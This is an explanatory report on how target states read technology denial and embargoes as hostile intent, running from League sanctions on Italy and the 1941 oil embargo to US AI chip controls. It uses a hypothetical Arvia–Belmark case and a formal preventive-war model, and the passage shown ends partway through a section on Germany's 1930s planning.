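# How States Have Read Technology Denial: From the 1941 Oil Embargo to AI Chip Controls

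## What does it mean to read technology denial as hostile intent, and how can we tell that a state did?

Technology denial is a government's refusal to let another state obtain equipment, know-how or inputs. The United States cut off oil to Japan in 1941. Western governments kept advanced machinery from the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, the target government had to work out what the refusal meant. A supplier that stops selling may be protecting its own manufacturers, punishing a particular act, trying to keep a rival weak, or preparing for war. A government that mistakes one of these motives for another can give way needlessly or attack a state that had no plan to fight.

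Governments usually deny technology through an export control, a rule that certain goods or know-how may leave the country only with a government licence. An embargo bans the sale of certain goods to a named country. A government can declare an embargo openly or create one by leaving licence applications unanswered, in which case the target has to guess whether it faces a delay or a ban. Oil is a material, not a technology, but this report includes the 1941 embargo because its target also had to judge whether the denial showed hostile intent.

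Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. India's 1974 nuclear test is the standard example. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, recounts that India used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. Dual-use goods also make a refusal harder to interpret. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the more closely a country's firms, army and state are tied together, the harder it is for a supplier to tell civilian buyers from military ones, and that Washington has therefore moved from refusing particular Chinese buyers to restricting the whole country. The target sees only the wider ban,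 which is consistent with an economic motive as well as a military one.

### Five readings of a refusal

States that deny technology have different aims. Goswami mentions outright long-term denial, delay meant to bring the target to the bargaining table, and graded schemes. The target can read the denial in five ways: as a trade dispute, an unfriendly act, containment, strangulation or preparation for attack.

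An invented case shows how they differ. Arvia buys nine tenths of its precision bearings from its neighbour Belmark and uses them in trains, power stations and fighter engines. Belmark then stops granting export licences for the bearings. Arvia has enough in stock for fourteen months.

| Reading | What Arvian officials think Belmark is doing | What a minister says behind closed doors | What Arvia does |
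|---|---|---|---|
| Trade dispute | Helping its own firms, or holding out for a better price | "What do they want for the licences?" | Sends a trade delegation and offers a tariff cut |
| Unfriendly act | Punishing Arvia for something it did | "This is about the fishing boats we seized." | Recalls its ambassador, bans Belmark's wine, leaves the army alone |
| Containment | Keeping Arvia from growing stronger, with no plan to attack it | "They won't sell to us again, whatever we sign." | Pays for a bearing factory at home and buys through third countries |
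| Strangulation | Cutting off something without which Arvia's economy or armed forces will collapse | "By next summer the squadrons are grounded." | Rations bearings, sets a date by which talks must succeed, asks the general staff what it could seize |
| Preparation for attack | Weakening Arvia before an invasion | "They want our aircraft on the ground because they are coming." | Disperses its aircraft, calls up reserves, considers striking first |

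A government reads technology denial as hostile intent when it sees the denial as containment rather than just an unfriendly act. A government that sees a trade dispute or a punishment believes that settling the quarrel will restore its supply. Once it sees containment, it believes that the sender wants it permanently weaker and that no concession on the matter at hand will help. It can believe this without expecting war.

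Strangulation differs from the other readings on the scale because it concerns the harm the target expects more than the purpose behind the denial. An Arvian minister may be sure that Belmark's leaders don't want war and still favour going to war, because Arvia loses the use of more aircraft every month it waits. A state can therefore go to war over denial without having read it as preparation for war, so the war alone doesn't show historians how the state read the denial.

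### Intent, belief and accuracy

What the sender intended, what the target believed, and whether the belief was correct are separate matters that are easy to confuse in arguments about technology denial. The reactions to the American chip rules of 7 October 2022 are an example. Kot reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the aim was to undermine China's military capacity and that Washington was "not seeking a decoupling". An expert on the chip industry told the New York Times that, five years earlier, such rules would have sounded like "an act of war". Raimondo was describing her government's purpose and the expert was describing the severity of the rules, so neither remark is evidence of what anyone in the Chinese leadership believed.

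Even the sender's purpose can be hard to establish. Chinese officials have accused Washington of using export controls to hobble China's economy. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) counters that the 2018 statute behind the controls refers to preserving US "qualitative military superiority", and that the Commerce Department emphasised China's military modernisation under both the first Trump administration and Biden. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* argues that the Biden rules "deliberately blur the boundaries" between military confrontation and economic competition, and that one of their aims is to secure American technological leadership. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the statute limits controls to genuine national security concerns, yet the United States now negotiates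 over them in trade deals. A target that can bargain for a licence has some reason to see the controls as part of a trade dispute.

These accounts can all be true, because officials who want to slow missile research and officials who want to protect an industrial lead can support the same rule. The target may therefore face several intentions at once, some of which nobody in the sending government has stated in public.

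It is harder still to tell whether the target was right, because that requires the secret papers of both sides. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British and American leaders judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but deliberately left aside whether they judged correctly. To answer that, she would first have had to establish what German and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. The way a crisis ended does not show whether the target was right. If Arvia strikes because it expects an invasion, the war that follows does not show that Belmark had planned one. A mistaken belief can also be reasonable. If Belmark's army happened to hold large manoeuvres that spring, a careful Arvian government might have reached the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

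### Which evidence counts for most

Records of secret deliberations and military orders are the strongest evidence of what a target state believed. Private diplomatic notes are weaker evidence, and public protests and propaganda are the weakest.

Public language comes last because a target can gain by sounding threatened. Alarm can win sympathy in third countries, give the sender's own exporters an argument against the ban, and prepare the population for rationing. Arvia's foreign minister might talk of strangulation on television while the cabinet thought it was haggling over tariffs. A government that had decided on a surprise attack would instead want its public language calm. A diplomatic note is usually more exact, but its writer still wants to persuade the reader.

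Some quantitative evidence supports the preference for private statements. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical learning methods on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, the confrontation between Moscow and the Western powers over the divided city. They compared Soviet actions, private statements and public statements with the White House's estimates of Soviet resolve. Actions moved the estimates most, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were noisier. The study measured what American officials found informative, not what was true, but those officials had strong reason to try to tell the two apart.

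Katagiri and Min acknowledge that many scholars of crises have argued the reverse. In that view, a public threat is more believable because backing down in front of a large audience hurts a leader, while private words can be abandoned with little consequence. That argument is strong for an ultimatum with a date in it but much weaker for a complaint. A minister who says on television that Belmark is strangling the country has promised nothing and can drop the phrase the following week.

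Memoirs are weaker evidence than documents written at the time. *The Craft of International History* (2009), a handbook of method, compares accounts of the December 1959 meeting of four Western leaders at Rambouillet. All four described the meeting in their memoirs, and their accounts differ wildly, while the British and French minutes, kept separately, nearly agree. In his memoir, President Eisenhower rejects a French proposal for a three-power directorate; in both sets of minutes, he himself suggests secret three-power machinery. Interviews carry a similar risk. In *The Choice for Europe*, a history of European integration, Moravcsik ranked "hard" primary sources above "soft" ones for finding out what governments wanted. One critic accepted the ranking but doubted that Moravcsik's hundred-odd interviews were a good example of it.

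Secret papers can mislead too. In December 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told colleagues in Washington that he had refused to assure the British of support for their independent nuclear force. *The Craft of International History* compares this with an American official's notes of the London conversation, in which McNamara said yes when asked whether he would say publicly that the United States would help. That answer would have upset someone at the Washington meeting. Officials adjust what they say to suit their colleagues, and a general staff that describes a foreign ban in the darkest terms may want a larger budget. Orders are harder to fake. Dispersing aircraft, for example, burns fuel and disrupts training, and the people who order it hope that no outsider will notice. Plans are weaker evidence than orders, because general staffs draw up plans for wars they never expect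 to fight.

A single alarming document therefore proves little. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to check, for each explanation, whether the assessment of the adversary changed when the supposed cause changed, and whether officials gave that cause as their reason. Both checks also apply to technology denial. If Arvia read the bearing ban as preparation for attack, its military preparations should have changed soon after the ban, and the minutes should mention bearings. If the call-up came before the ban, something else alarmed the cabinet.

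It also matters who wrote a document. In Yarhi-Milo's three cases, political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the other side's leaders, while intelligence services relied on what they were best at counting, the adversary's weapons. An intelligence estimate that refers to imminent attack is evidence of what the service thought, but the cabinet may have disregarded it.

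### The trouble with famous cases

The surviving records of how leaders reasoned are uneven. All the observers in Yarhi-Milo's study were Western democracies, because the records of non-democracies were too thin, but most of the states that have faced denial from the West were not democracies. The best evidence comes from states that went to war and lost, because defeat opened many of the files of Italy, Germany and Japan. Japan's records of its deliberations over the American embargo are the richest of all. Democracies can also be slow to open their files. A historian recalled in a 2010 lecture, published as E-International Relations' *The State of International History*, that in 1971 the French foreign ministry's papers from just after the First World War were still closed. Chinese minutes on the 2022 chip rules are unlikely to be available soon.

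A worse problem is that the best-known embargoes are the ones that were followed by war. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) showed that choosing cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. Geddes retested the conclusions of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and they changed every time.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that four of twenty embargoes ended in war. The target's leaders complained of strangulation in all four, but also in twelve of the sixteen embargoes that ended peacefully. War then followed 25% of the embargoes with complaints, compared with 20% of all embargoes, so the complaint is almost useless as a warning. Someone who studied only the four wars could not see this and would conclude that the complaint foretells war.

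*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias that draws some of its examples from studies of international deterrence, argues that the bias should worry researchers who work closely on cases even if they do not care how far their findings generalise. That includes historians who want only to understand 1941, not to state a law about embargoes. The claim that the oil embargo caused Japan's decision implies something about what embargoes can do, so embargoes that did not lead to war are relevant to it. The article also finds that warnings about selection bias have caused misunderstanding. Studying one war closely is fine as long as it is compared with other cases.

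Goswami draws on denial in the nuclear, space, defence and computing sectors, and describes targets that develop the technology at home, find substitute suppliers, form blocs with other excluded states, or smuggle. None of the responses is military. A reader who knew only those cases would think denial stimulates industry, just as one who knew only Pearl Harbor would think it leads to war.

Italy, Germany and Japan therefore need to be compared with cases such as India, which nuclear suppliers shut out for decades and which fought none of them over it. CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted sales to communist countries from about 1950 to 1994, adds a great-power rivalry that never became a direct war. But according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Soviet Union obtained key technologies even as the controls kept expanding. A government's calm about a leaky embargo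 is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to a tight one. Iran is the case most relevant to whether a fearful reading of denial was correct.

Six cases are too few to estimate how often denial leads to war, and all six are large disputes. Licensing offices reject applications every week, and the foreign firms buy elsewhere or do without, but historians rarely study these routine refusals.

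## Why would a refusal to sell look like preparation for war?

When Belmark refuses to sell bearings to Arvia, Arvia's leaders may start planning for war even if Belmark has not moved any soldiers. They may take the refusal as a sign that Belmark is about to attack, or think they could win a war this year but not next year. They may also expect the trade never to resume, or decide that Belmark will keep up the pressure whatever they concede.

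### The refusal as a clue

A government that expects to fight its neighbour has a reason to stop supplying parts for the neighbour's fighter engines, so a refusal to sell is some evidence of a plan to attack. Its strength depends on how often governments with no such plan also refuse. Suppose Arvia's analysts put the chance that Belmark is planning an attack at 5%, and think Belmark would cut off the bearings 95% of the time if it were. If a peaceful Belmark would cut them off one time in five, the refusal raises the chance of a planned attack from 5% to 20%. If a peaceful Belmark would do so half the time, to protect its industry or to punish Arvia, the chance rises only to about 9%. An analyst who considers only what a hostile Belmark would do will overestimate the strength of this evidence. A hostile Belmark might even keep selling to avoid giving Arvia any warning.

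Political scientists call the wider problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. Britain between the world wars needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten the trade of any country with a coast. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted them to be insecure, but they still had to worry about what British ships could do. Similarly, Belmark may withhold bearings only to avoid facing a well-maintained Arvian air force, but Arvia sees that it is losing its air force. Because the bearings are dual-use, Belmark may have based the ban on a guess about who would use them, and Arvia has to guess at Belmark's reasons.

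A target takes alarm sooner when underestimating a threat would do it more harm. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to every disturbance. Arvia would have time to work out the reason for the refusal if it had two years' stock of bearings, but with only two months' stock it would have to act on its first guess.

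Leaders also tend to suspect hostile motives first. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), leaders who are unpleasantly surprised by another state usually conclude that they misread its motives, when they may have misread its circumstances. Belmark might have stopped exporting because its own railways were short of bearings, but Arvian ministers are unlikely to think of that first.

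### The closing window

A target can also go to war without expecting an attack, because it believes its chances of winning are falling. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard account of this closing window, starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war destroys things and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. One reason they may not reach a settlement is that no authority can enforce it, so a state that is about to become relatively stronger cannot bind itself not to use its new strength.

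In Fearon's analysis, the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. In the Arvian case, Arvia's bearings run out and its squadrons stop flying. Belmark then asks for the disputed fishing grounds and, a year later, for a border valley. It never needs to invade, because Arvia can no longer refuse. Fearon's argument holds even if both governments understand each other perfectly, because unlike the usual form of the security dilemma, it doesn't depend on a mistake about motives.

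Pre-emptive war has a different logic, which matches the reading of denial as preparation for attack. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peace between them is stable if the advantage of striking first is greater than their combined losses from fighting. Suppose Arvia wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if it is attacked first, and each side's losses from war equal a tenth of the value of the stakes. The advantage of 0.3 exceeds the combined losses of 0.2, so at least one side will want to attack however they divide the stakes. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a first-strike advantage large enough to cause war by itself. Even in July 1914 they didn't reason this way, having lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More often, a first-strike advantage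 makes other disputes harder to settle.

Fear of decline seems to have mattered more often. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and notes that German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. But he also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

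### A worked model

A small model shows how much decline it takes to lead to war. Arvia and Belmark divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as the income from the fishing grounds. If Arvia fights now, it can expect to win a share p1 of the prize permanently, less c a year for the damage. If it fights after the bearings have run out, it can expect only p2, less the same c. Arvia values next year's income at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of this year's, so a steady income of x a year is worth x/(1 − δ) in total.

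The value of fighting now is therefore

(p1 − c)/(1 − δ).

If Arvia waits, the most Belmark can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year Belmark is stronger and has no reason to leave Arvia more than it could get by fighting at that point, which is p2 − c. The most that waiting can be worth is therefore

1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ).

Arvia fights if the value of fighting now is greater than the value of waiting. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition

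p1 − δ·p2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, written from the declining state's point of view, with the cost of war spread over the years. If p1 = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11.

| Share after the bearings run out (p2) | p1 − δ·p2 | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting is worth | Arvia's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.095 | 4.0 | 4.15 | Waits |
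| About 0.43 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Could go either way |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Fights |

A drop of about seven points, from 0.5 to 0.43, is enough to make war worthwhile for Arvia. That seems very little, and it depends on the harsh assumption that Belmark will squeeze a weakened Arvia as hard as it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead assumes that the declining state keeps what both sides save by not fighting. If war would also cost Belmark 0.1 a year, an Arvia whose share had fallen to 0.3 would then receive 0.4 a year in peace instead of 0.2. Waiting would be worth as much as 4.6, so Arvia would wait. The break-even point moves from 0.43 down to about 0.23. The same loss of military strength can therefore lead to war or not, depending on how the target expects the sender to treat it once it is weak.

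### Draining a stock and slowing growth

Powell's general result is that this kind of war requires a large, rapid shift in power. Running down a target's stock of something is therefore more dangerous than slowing its growth, even if the total loss is the same.

Suppose Belmark sells Arvia bearings but refuses to sell it the machine tools to modernise its factories, and Arvia's share falls by 0.02 a year for ten years, from 0.5 to 0.3. To keep Arvia from fighting in the first year, Belmark has to let it have 0.58 of the prize, which is generous but possible, and a little less in each later year. If the whole fall comes at once, Belmark would have to hand over 2.2 in the first year, more than twice the whole prize. Even with the slow fall, Belmark would face a war if it refused to give up more than half the prize in the first year, so a state that slows its rival's growth needs to be accommodating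 about other things.

A dwindling stock also gives the target a deadline. Arvia has enough bearings for fourteen months, but its generals will want to keep back enough for a campaign, so they may tell the cabinet that it has only eight months to decide whether to fight. Japan's falling oil reserves had the same effect in 1941. When denial only slows growth, there is no such deadline, and ministers can disagree for years about whether the country is declining.

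The distinction no longer holds if slower growth means missing a single decisive step. Powell discusses territory that two states divide bit by bit. Small transfers that change the military balance a little need not lead to war, but transferring a mountain pass can, if holding it greatly improves one side's chances. A technology that gave a lasting advantage to whoever acquired it first would be like the pass, and people disagree about whether advanced AI chips are such a technology.

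### Trade that the target expects to lose

In the model, Arvia's cabinet needs an estimate of p2. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders base it on the trade they expect. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, places this theory between liberalism and realism. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it. Realists, who see states as competing for security, hold that dependence on trade is a weakness that states may try to escape by seizing what they need. In Copeland's theory, dependence encourages peace as long as a state expects good trade in the future, and war once it expects to lose that trade.

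Copeland gives a simple example in his reply to three reviews of his book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Two countries each start with an economy of 100. Trade raises one of them to 110, and its industry specialises to suit. If the trade stops, its economy falls to 85, because its factories now need inputs it cannot get. Liberals count the 10 it gained from trade, and realists count the 15 by which it is worse off than before. Copeland adds the two and puts the country's dependence at 25. Even if the country gets back to 100 after five years, it has lost ground it may never regain if its rivals have reached 115, 120 and 130.

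On this view, a refusal to sell does harm mainly by changing what the target expects in later years. A complete ban with a believable end date may alarm a government less than a partial ban that looks likely to expand. Copeland also describes a "trade-security spiral", in which one state's effort to reduce its dependence worries another, which then reduces its own. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses "spiral" for any self-reinforcing conflict and treats the security dilemma as only one cause. Arvia's bearing factory could start a trade-security spiral. Belmark might think Arvia is preparing to do without it and conclude that it should cut off other goods while that would still hurt Arvia.

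A country that depends on imports may go to war even if no one has yet refused to sell to it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* models a rising country that needs more imported raw materials every year and a leading country that may be able to blockade it in a war. If the leader can impose a blockade, the rising country may strike first, because its position in a war can worsen even as its economy grows. Economists usually expect the leader to strike first, before it is overtaken. The rising country may attack the leader or a third region that has the materials, and it may attack that region even when it knows the leader will respond with war. Jervis had noted the same motive in 1978: states that are not self-sufficient try to control the sources of their supplies, which alarms other states with interests there. In some cases in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, the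 leader does better to give up its power to blockade, but never when the rising country is catching up fast enough to worry it for other reasons.

Copeland's theory is neat, but the evidence for it is less secure. He covers 40 periods of great-power crisis and war from 1790 to 1991 and counts 86.7% as supporting it. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer in the roundtable that McAllister and colleagues organized, objects that nearly every period on the list ended in a crisis or a war. The list omits relations between Britain and the United States after 1896, a peaceful case that could have counted against the theory. Geddes found the same fault in other famous comparisons. Copeland also checks whether tension rose within each period as trade expectations fell, which helps, but this cannot show how often expectations fell without a crisis or war. Erik Gartzke thinks that emphasizing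 future trade adds little, because the older argument about the cost of losing trade was always about the future. Patrick Shea, also in the roundtable, asks why states that act on expectations go to war only after trade has collapsed. Copeland replies that great powers dislike spirals of hostility and try diplomacy before they give up on trade, which is plausible but makes it harder to say in advance when the theory predicts war.

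In *A World Safe for Commerce*, Copeland applies the argument to the United States and China and suggests that each could lower the danger by improving the other's expectations of trade.

### Promises the target does not believe

Pressure gives its target a reason to comply only if complying would end the pressure. Thomas Schelling made the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966): a threat to shoot someone who takes another step also has to carry a promise, which strategists call an assurance, not to shoot if he stops. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), similarly defines trust as the belief that the other side would prefer cooperating to taking advantage of one's own cooperation. If Arvia believes that Belmark will withhold bearings whatever Arvia does, then it expects to lose the fishing boats by returning them and gain nothing.

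A target can doubt an assurance even when it thinks the sender is honest. Jervis pointed out that even committed leaders cannot bind their successors. Belmark may also have several motives, as Washington seems to have had with its chip controls, so a concession that satisfies its foreign ministry may not sway its army or its bearing manufacturers. The concession may also weaken the target. If Belmark offers to resume sales if Arvia scraps a third of its fighters, Arvia has to consider what Belmark could demand next, when Arvia has fewer fighters to defend itself.

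Fearon uses an example from 1939, when Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid. The same reasoning applies to an embargo. In the model, an assurance is a promise that Arvia's yearly income after it weakens will be nearer 0.4 than 0.2, and Arvia waits if it believes that promise.

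### What the model leaves out

The model treats Arvia as one calculating person who knows the odds, but real governments fight for reasons it leaves out. Jervis observes in *War and Misperception* that a state might rationally fight a war it was certain to lose, for honour or to impress other countries with its willingness to fight. Leaders also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so a cabinet whose stocks are shrinking may accept odds it would have refused in a dispute over something it did not already have.

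Powell describes how a country can go to war because power is shifting between groups inside it, even if it would have stayed at peace had it acted as one. An Arvian air force chief whose influence depends on flying squadrons will lose that influence if they are grounded, so he has his own reason to act soon. Fordham makes a related point about cabinets. If political pressure has already removed everyone who would have accepted a humiliating deal, the minutes will show ministers agreeing on strategy, and a historian may wrongly conclude that domestic politics played no part.

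The model's most serious omission may be error, because leaders' mistakes don't cancel out. Jervis thinks a country is especially likely to strike when it believes it can win now, sees little hope in diplomacy and expects its military position to deteriorate. These beliefs are logically independent, but he suggests that despair about diplomacy and the future military position can lead leaders to exaggerate their chances of winning now, since otherwise they would have no way out. In the model, an Arvia that expects its share to fall from 0.5 to 0.45 waits. If the general staff convinces itself that today's share is 0.55, the left-hand side rises from 0.095 to 0.145, and Arvia fights over a very small decline.

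Even without such errors, the model would not predict individual wars. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### The case that denial prevents war

Many officials who impose embargoes think they are making war less likely, and they have two good arguments. One is that denial leaves the target too weak to fight. The model supports this argument if they act early enough. With the same costs and discount factor, a state that could win only a fifth of the prize today would not fight, however much weaker it expected to become, as long as the sender made it a good enough offer in the meantime. War would be worth 1 to it in total, the same as one year of the whole prize. Denial is most dangerous against a target that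 is strong now and will be weak soon, and that is also when a sender is most likely to consider it.

The other argument is that denial shows resolve. Fearon explains that a signal is informative only if a less determined state would not want to send it. An embargo meets this test because, unlike a protest note, it costs the sender's exporters money. Shea reads the American oil embargo of 1941 as a signal that Washington would not let Japan attack the Soviet Union while it was fighting Germany, and Copeland himself writes that Tokyo understood the message. But the expense that makes an embargo convincing as a warning also makes it convincing as a sign of hostile plans. Arvia can tell from Belmark's losses that Belmark is serious, but not what it is serious about. Fearon adds that costly signals that carry a real risk of war can make war more likely.

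MIT OpenCourseWare course notes compare two theories of what causes war. In the deterrence model, war comes because an aggressor doubts that others will resist, so making concessions is a mistake. In the spiral model, a state brings on war by punishing a frightened opponent and expecting it to calm down. According to the notes, often one policy will work while the other makes things worse. *Deterrence and Perception*, an earlier article by Jervis, traces failures of deterrence to the two sides' different beliefs about how much harm a threat would do, or how likely it is to be carried out. An embargo invites both kinds of disagreement. Belmark may think it has inflicted a moderate loss as a warning, while Arvia thinks the loss is fatal and that worse is on the way.

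## Did the threat of embargo push Italy and Germany towards war in the 1930s?

The Cornell historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions from 1914 to 1945, that the threat of embargo did push Italy and Germany towards war. Embargoes, mostly on raw materials and credit, were meant to keep the peace by punishing aggression. Mulder contends that they frightened vulnerable states into seeking self-sufficiency, and then into seizing land to achieve it.

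The fear of embargo began with the First World War, when Britain and France blockaded Germany and its allies. Farrell (2022), in *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*, cites Mulder's estimate that the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in central Europe and 500,000 in the Ottoman Empire. Mulder doubts that the blockade decided the war, but both sides came to believe that it had. According to Thomas Coffey, who reviewed Mulder's book for the CIA's journal, German nationalists exaggerated the blockade's effect to spare the army the blame for losing.

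The victors then made the blockade a peacetime threat. They founded the League of Nations, and Article 16 of its covenant required members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its rules. Historians have usually thought League sanctions too weak. Mulder thinks they were strong enough that governments hesitated to use them and likely targets took drastic steps to escape them. CBHA's review, *The Economic Weapon*, quotes his conclusion: "Conquest appeared as an avenue of escape".

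### Where the threat worked

In 1921 the threat of sanctions stopped Yugoslavia's advance into Albania, and in 1925 it helped end a Greek incursion into Bulgaria. Mulder told a Hoover Institution interviewer that Yugoslavia and Greece preferred to back down because memories of the wartime blockade frightened them.

Judging by what they did, both governments read the threat of embargo as an unfriendly act. Neither country could hope to replace its imports. The League made only a small demand of each, to stop a particular military operation, and the pressure would end when the operation did. *Dr. Bruce Jentleson on Nicholas Mulder's "The Economic Weapon"* (Jentleson, 2022) cites a study of many sanctions cases that found a success rate of 51% when the sender sought modest policy changes, against 34% overall.

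### Italy and the oil embargo that never came

Benito Mussolini had already planned to conquer Ethiopia when the League of Nations sanctioned Italy. According to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*, a secret directive of December 1934 set the invasion for October 1935. The army invaded on schedule, and 52 of the League's 58 members agreed to punish Italy.

The sanctions took effect on 18 November 1935. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* lists the main measures: League members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money, buying its goods and supplying certain war materials. The import ban was meant to drain Italy's gold and foreign currency. Farrell describes the policy as a bet that Italy's economy would suffocate before its army won. British and French officials expected the summer rains to slow the campaign. Italy, which used poison gas, won in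 May 1936.

Members banned exports of scrap iron and iron ore to Italy, but not pig iron or steel billets, which Italian industry used far more. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes Winston Churchill's verdict that the measures were "merely such half-hearted sanctions as the aggressor would tolerate".

Oil was the largest gap in the League's sanctions. In 1935 Italy imported about 93% of its crude oil and the same share of its coal. League members discussed banning sales of both in November 1935, put off the decision and dropped the proposal in January 1936. In February a committee of experts estimated that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to take effect, and would work only if the United States, which was not a League member, limited its sales to Italy to their pre-1935 level. Otherwise, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and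 harder for Italy to buy. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an oil ban again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it.

The experts' doubts were only part of the reason London and Paris avoided an oil ban. Ristuccia explains that they wanted both to keep Italy as a counterweight to Germany and to save the League, and achieved neither. They also feared an Italian attack on their own possessions. *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* recounts that their foreign ministries drafted a compromise peace partly to avoid banning oil.

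Mussolini's government said different things about an oil embargo to different audiences. On 15 November the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, publicly discouraged abnormal sales of war materials. A week later Italy's ambassador read Hull a protest, which Hull recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1935). The ambassador said any limit on trade would amount to a sanction and have "the positive character of an unfriendly act". Hull asked whether Rome had also complained to Germany, which had restricted trade with the warring countries more tightly than the United States had. The ambassador didn't know. If Rome protested only to Washington, the protest looks more like bargaining than alarm.

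Rome hinted to Britain and France that an oil embargo could lead to war. On 3 December newspapers carried a report from Paris, included in the Press Association's *The Oil Problem*, that Mussolini had changed his mind and would now treat an embargo only as evidence of unfriendliness. Rome denied that it had ever meant anything stronger, but the correspondent wrote that informed people in Paris knew this was untrue. By then Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, had reportedly warned Italy that France would fight beside Britain if Italy attacked it. He had also reportedly suggested that League members might postpone the oil ban if Italian troops halted on an agreed line during peace talks. In February, the United Press Association's *Italy’s Threat to League* cited a correspondent in Rome who reported that Italy would call up more than a million conscripts if the League banned oil.

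In 1938 Mussolini told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Jentleson quotes him as calling it "an unmistakable catastrophe for me". The remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, and Mussolini may have been dramatising his victory for his host. Ristuccia notes that historians generally think Italy's army and stocks were already large enough to win whatever the League did short of war. In his own analysis he agrees with the experts that an oil embargo depended on the United States, and that Italian industry could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying it. But fear of an oil ban did affect the market, with the Italian price index for oil products rising from 85 to 120 between June and November 1935.

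Italy therefore saw the sanctions imposed on it as an unfriendly act and the threatened oil embargo as strangulation, though Mussolini expected to lose the Ethiopian campaign, not Italy's survival. Rome's threat of war over oil does not mean that it saw the ban as preparation for an attack on Italy. Propaganda at home went much further. Mussolini called the League an operating theatre in which Italy was "being vivisected", and women gave up their wedding rings to help the gold reserves. Jentleson points out that the government never melted the rings down and that many households' incomes rose as the army and war industries took on the unemployed.

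Mulder's case is stronger for what Italy did next. League members lifted the sanctions in July 1936, but Italy kept pursuing autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, and cut food imports until it produced 94% of its food at home. It did not become self-sufficient overall, and came to depend more on Germany. Mussolini had begun courting Hitler in December 1935, while the League was still undecided on an oil embargo, and he went on to intervene in the Spanish Civil War and seek more influence in the Balkans. In the ChinaTalk interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder says that Italy's decision to fight on Germany's side was less necessary than Germany's own war. The sanctions probably helped turn Italy towards Germany after it invaded Ethiopia, though they did not cause the invasion.

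### Germany and the memory of hunger

The League never imposed sanctions on Nazi Germany, so German leaders were reacting to a past blockade and to one they expected. Germany's armament programme needed imported ore and oil, but the country had very little foreign currency to pay for them. The Depression had made raw materials cheap, which left German industry more dependent on foreign supplies.

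Mulder directly links German war planning to the sanctions on Italy. In early December 1935, less than three weeks after the sanctions began, the Reich Defence Council met to plan for war. Those present included Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, and the military planners Alfred Jodl and Wilhelm Keitel. They agreed that Germany should study what was happening to Italy and develop "blockade resilience", the ability to keep fighting without imports.

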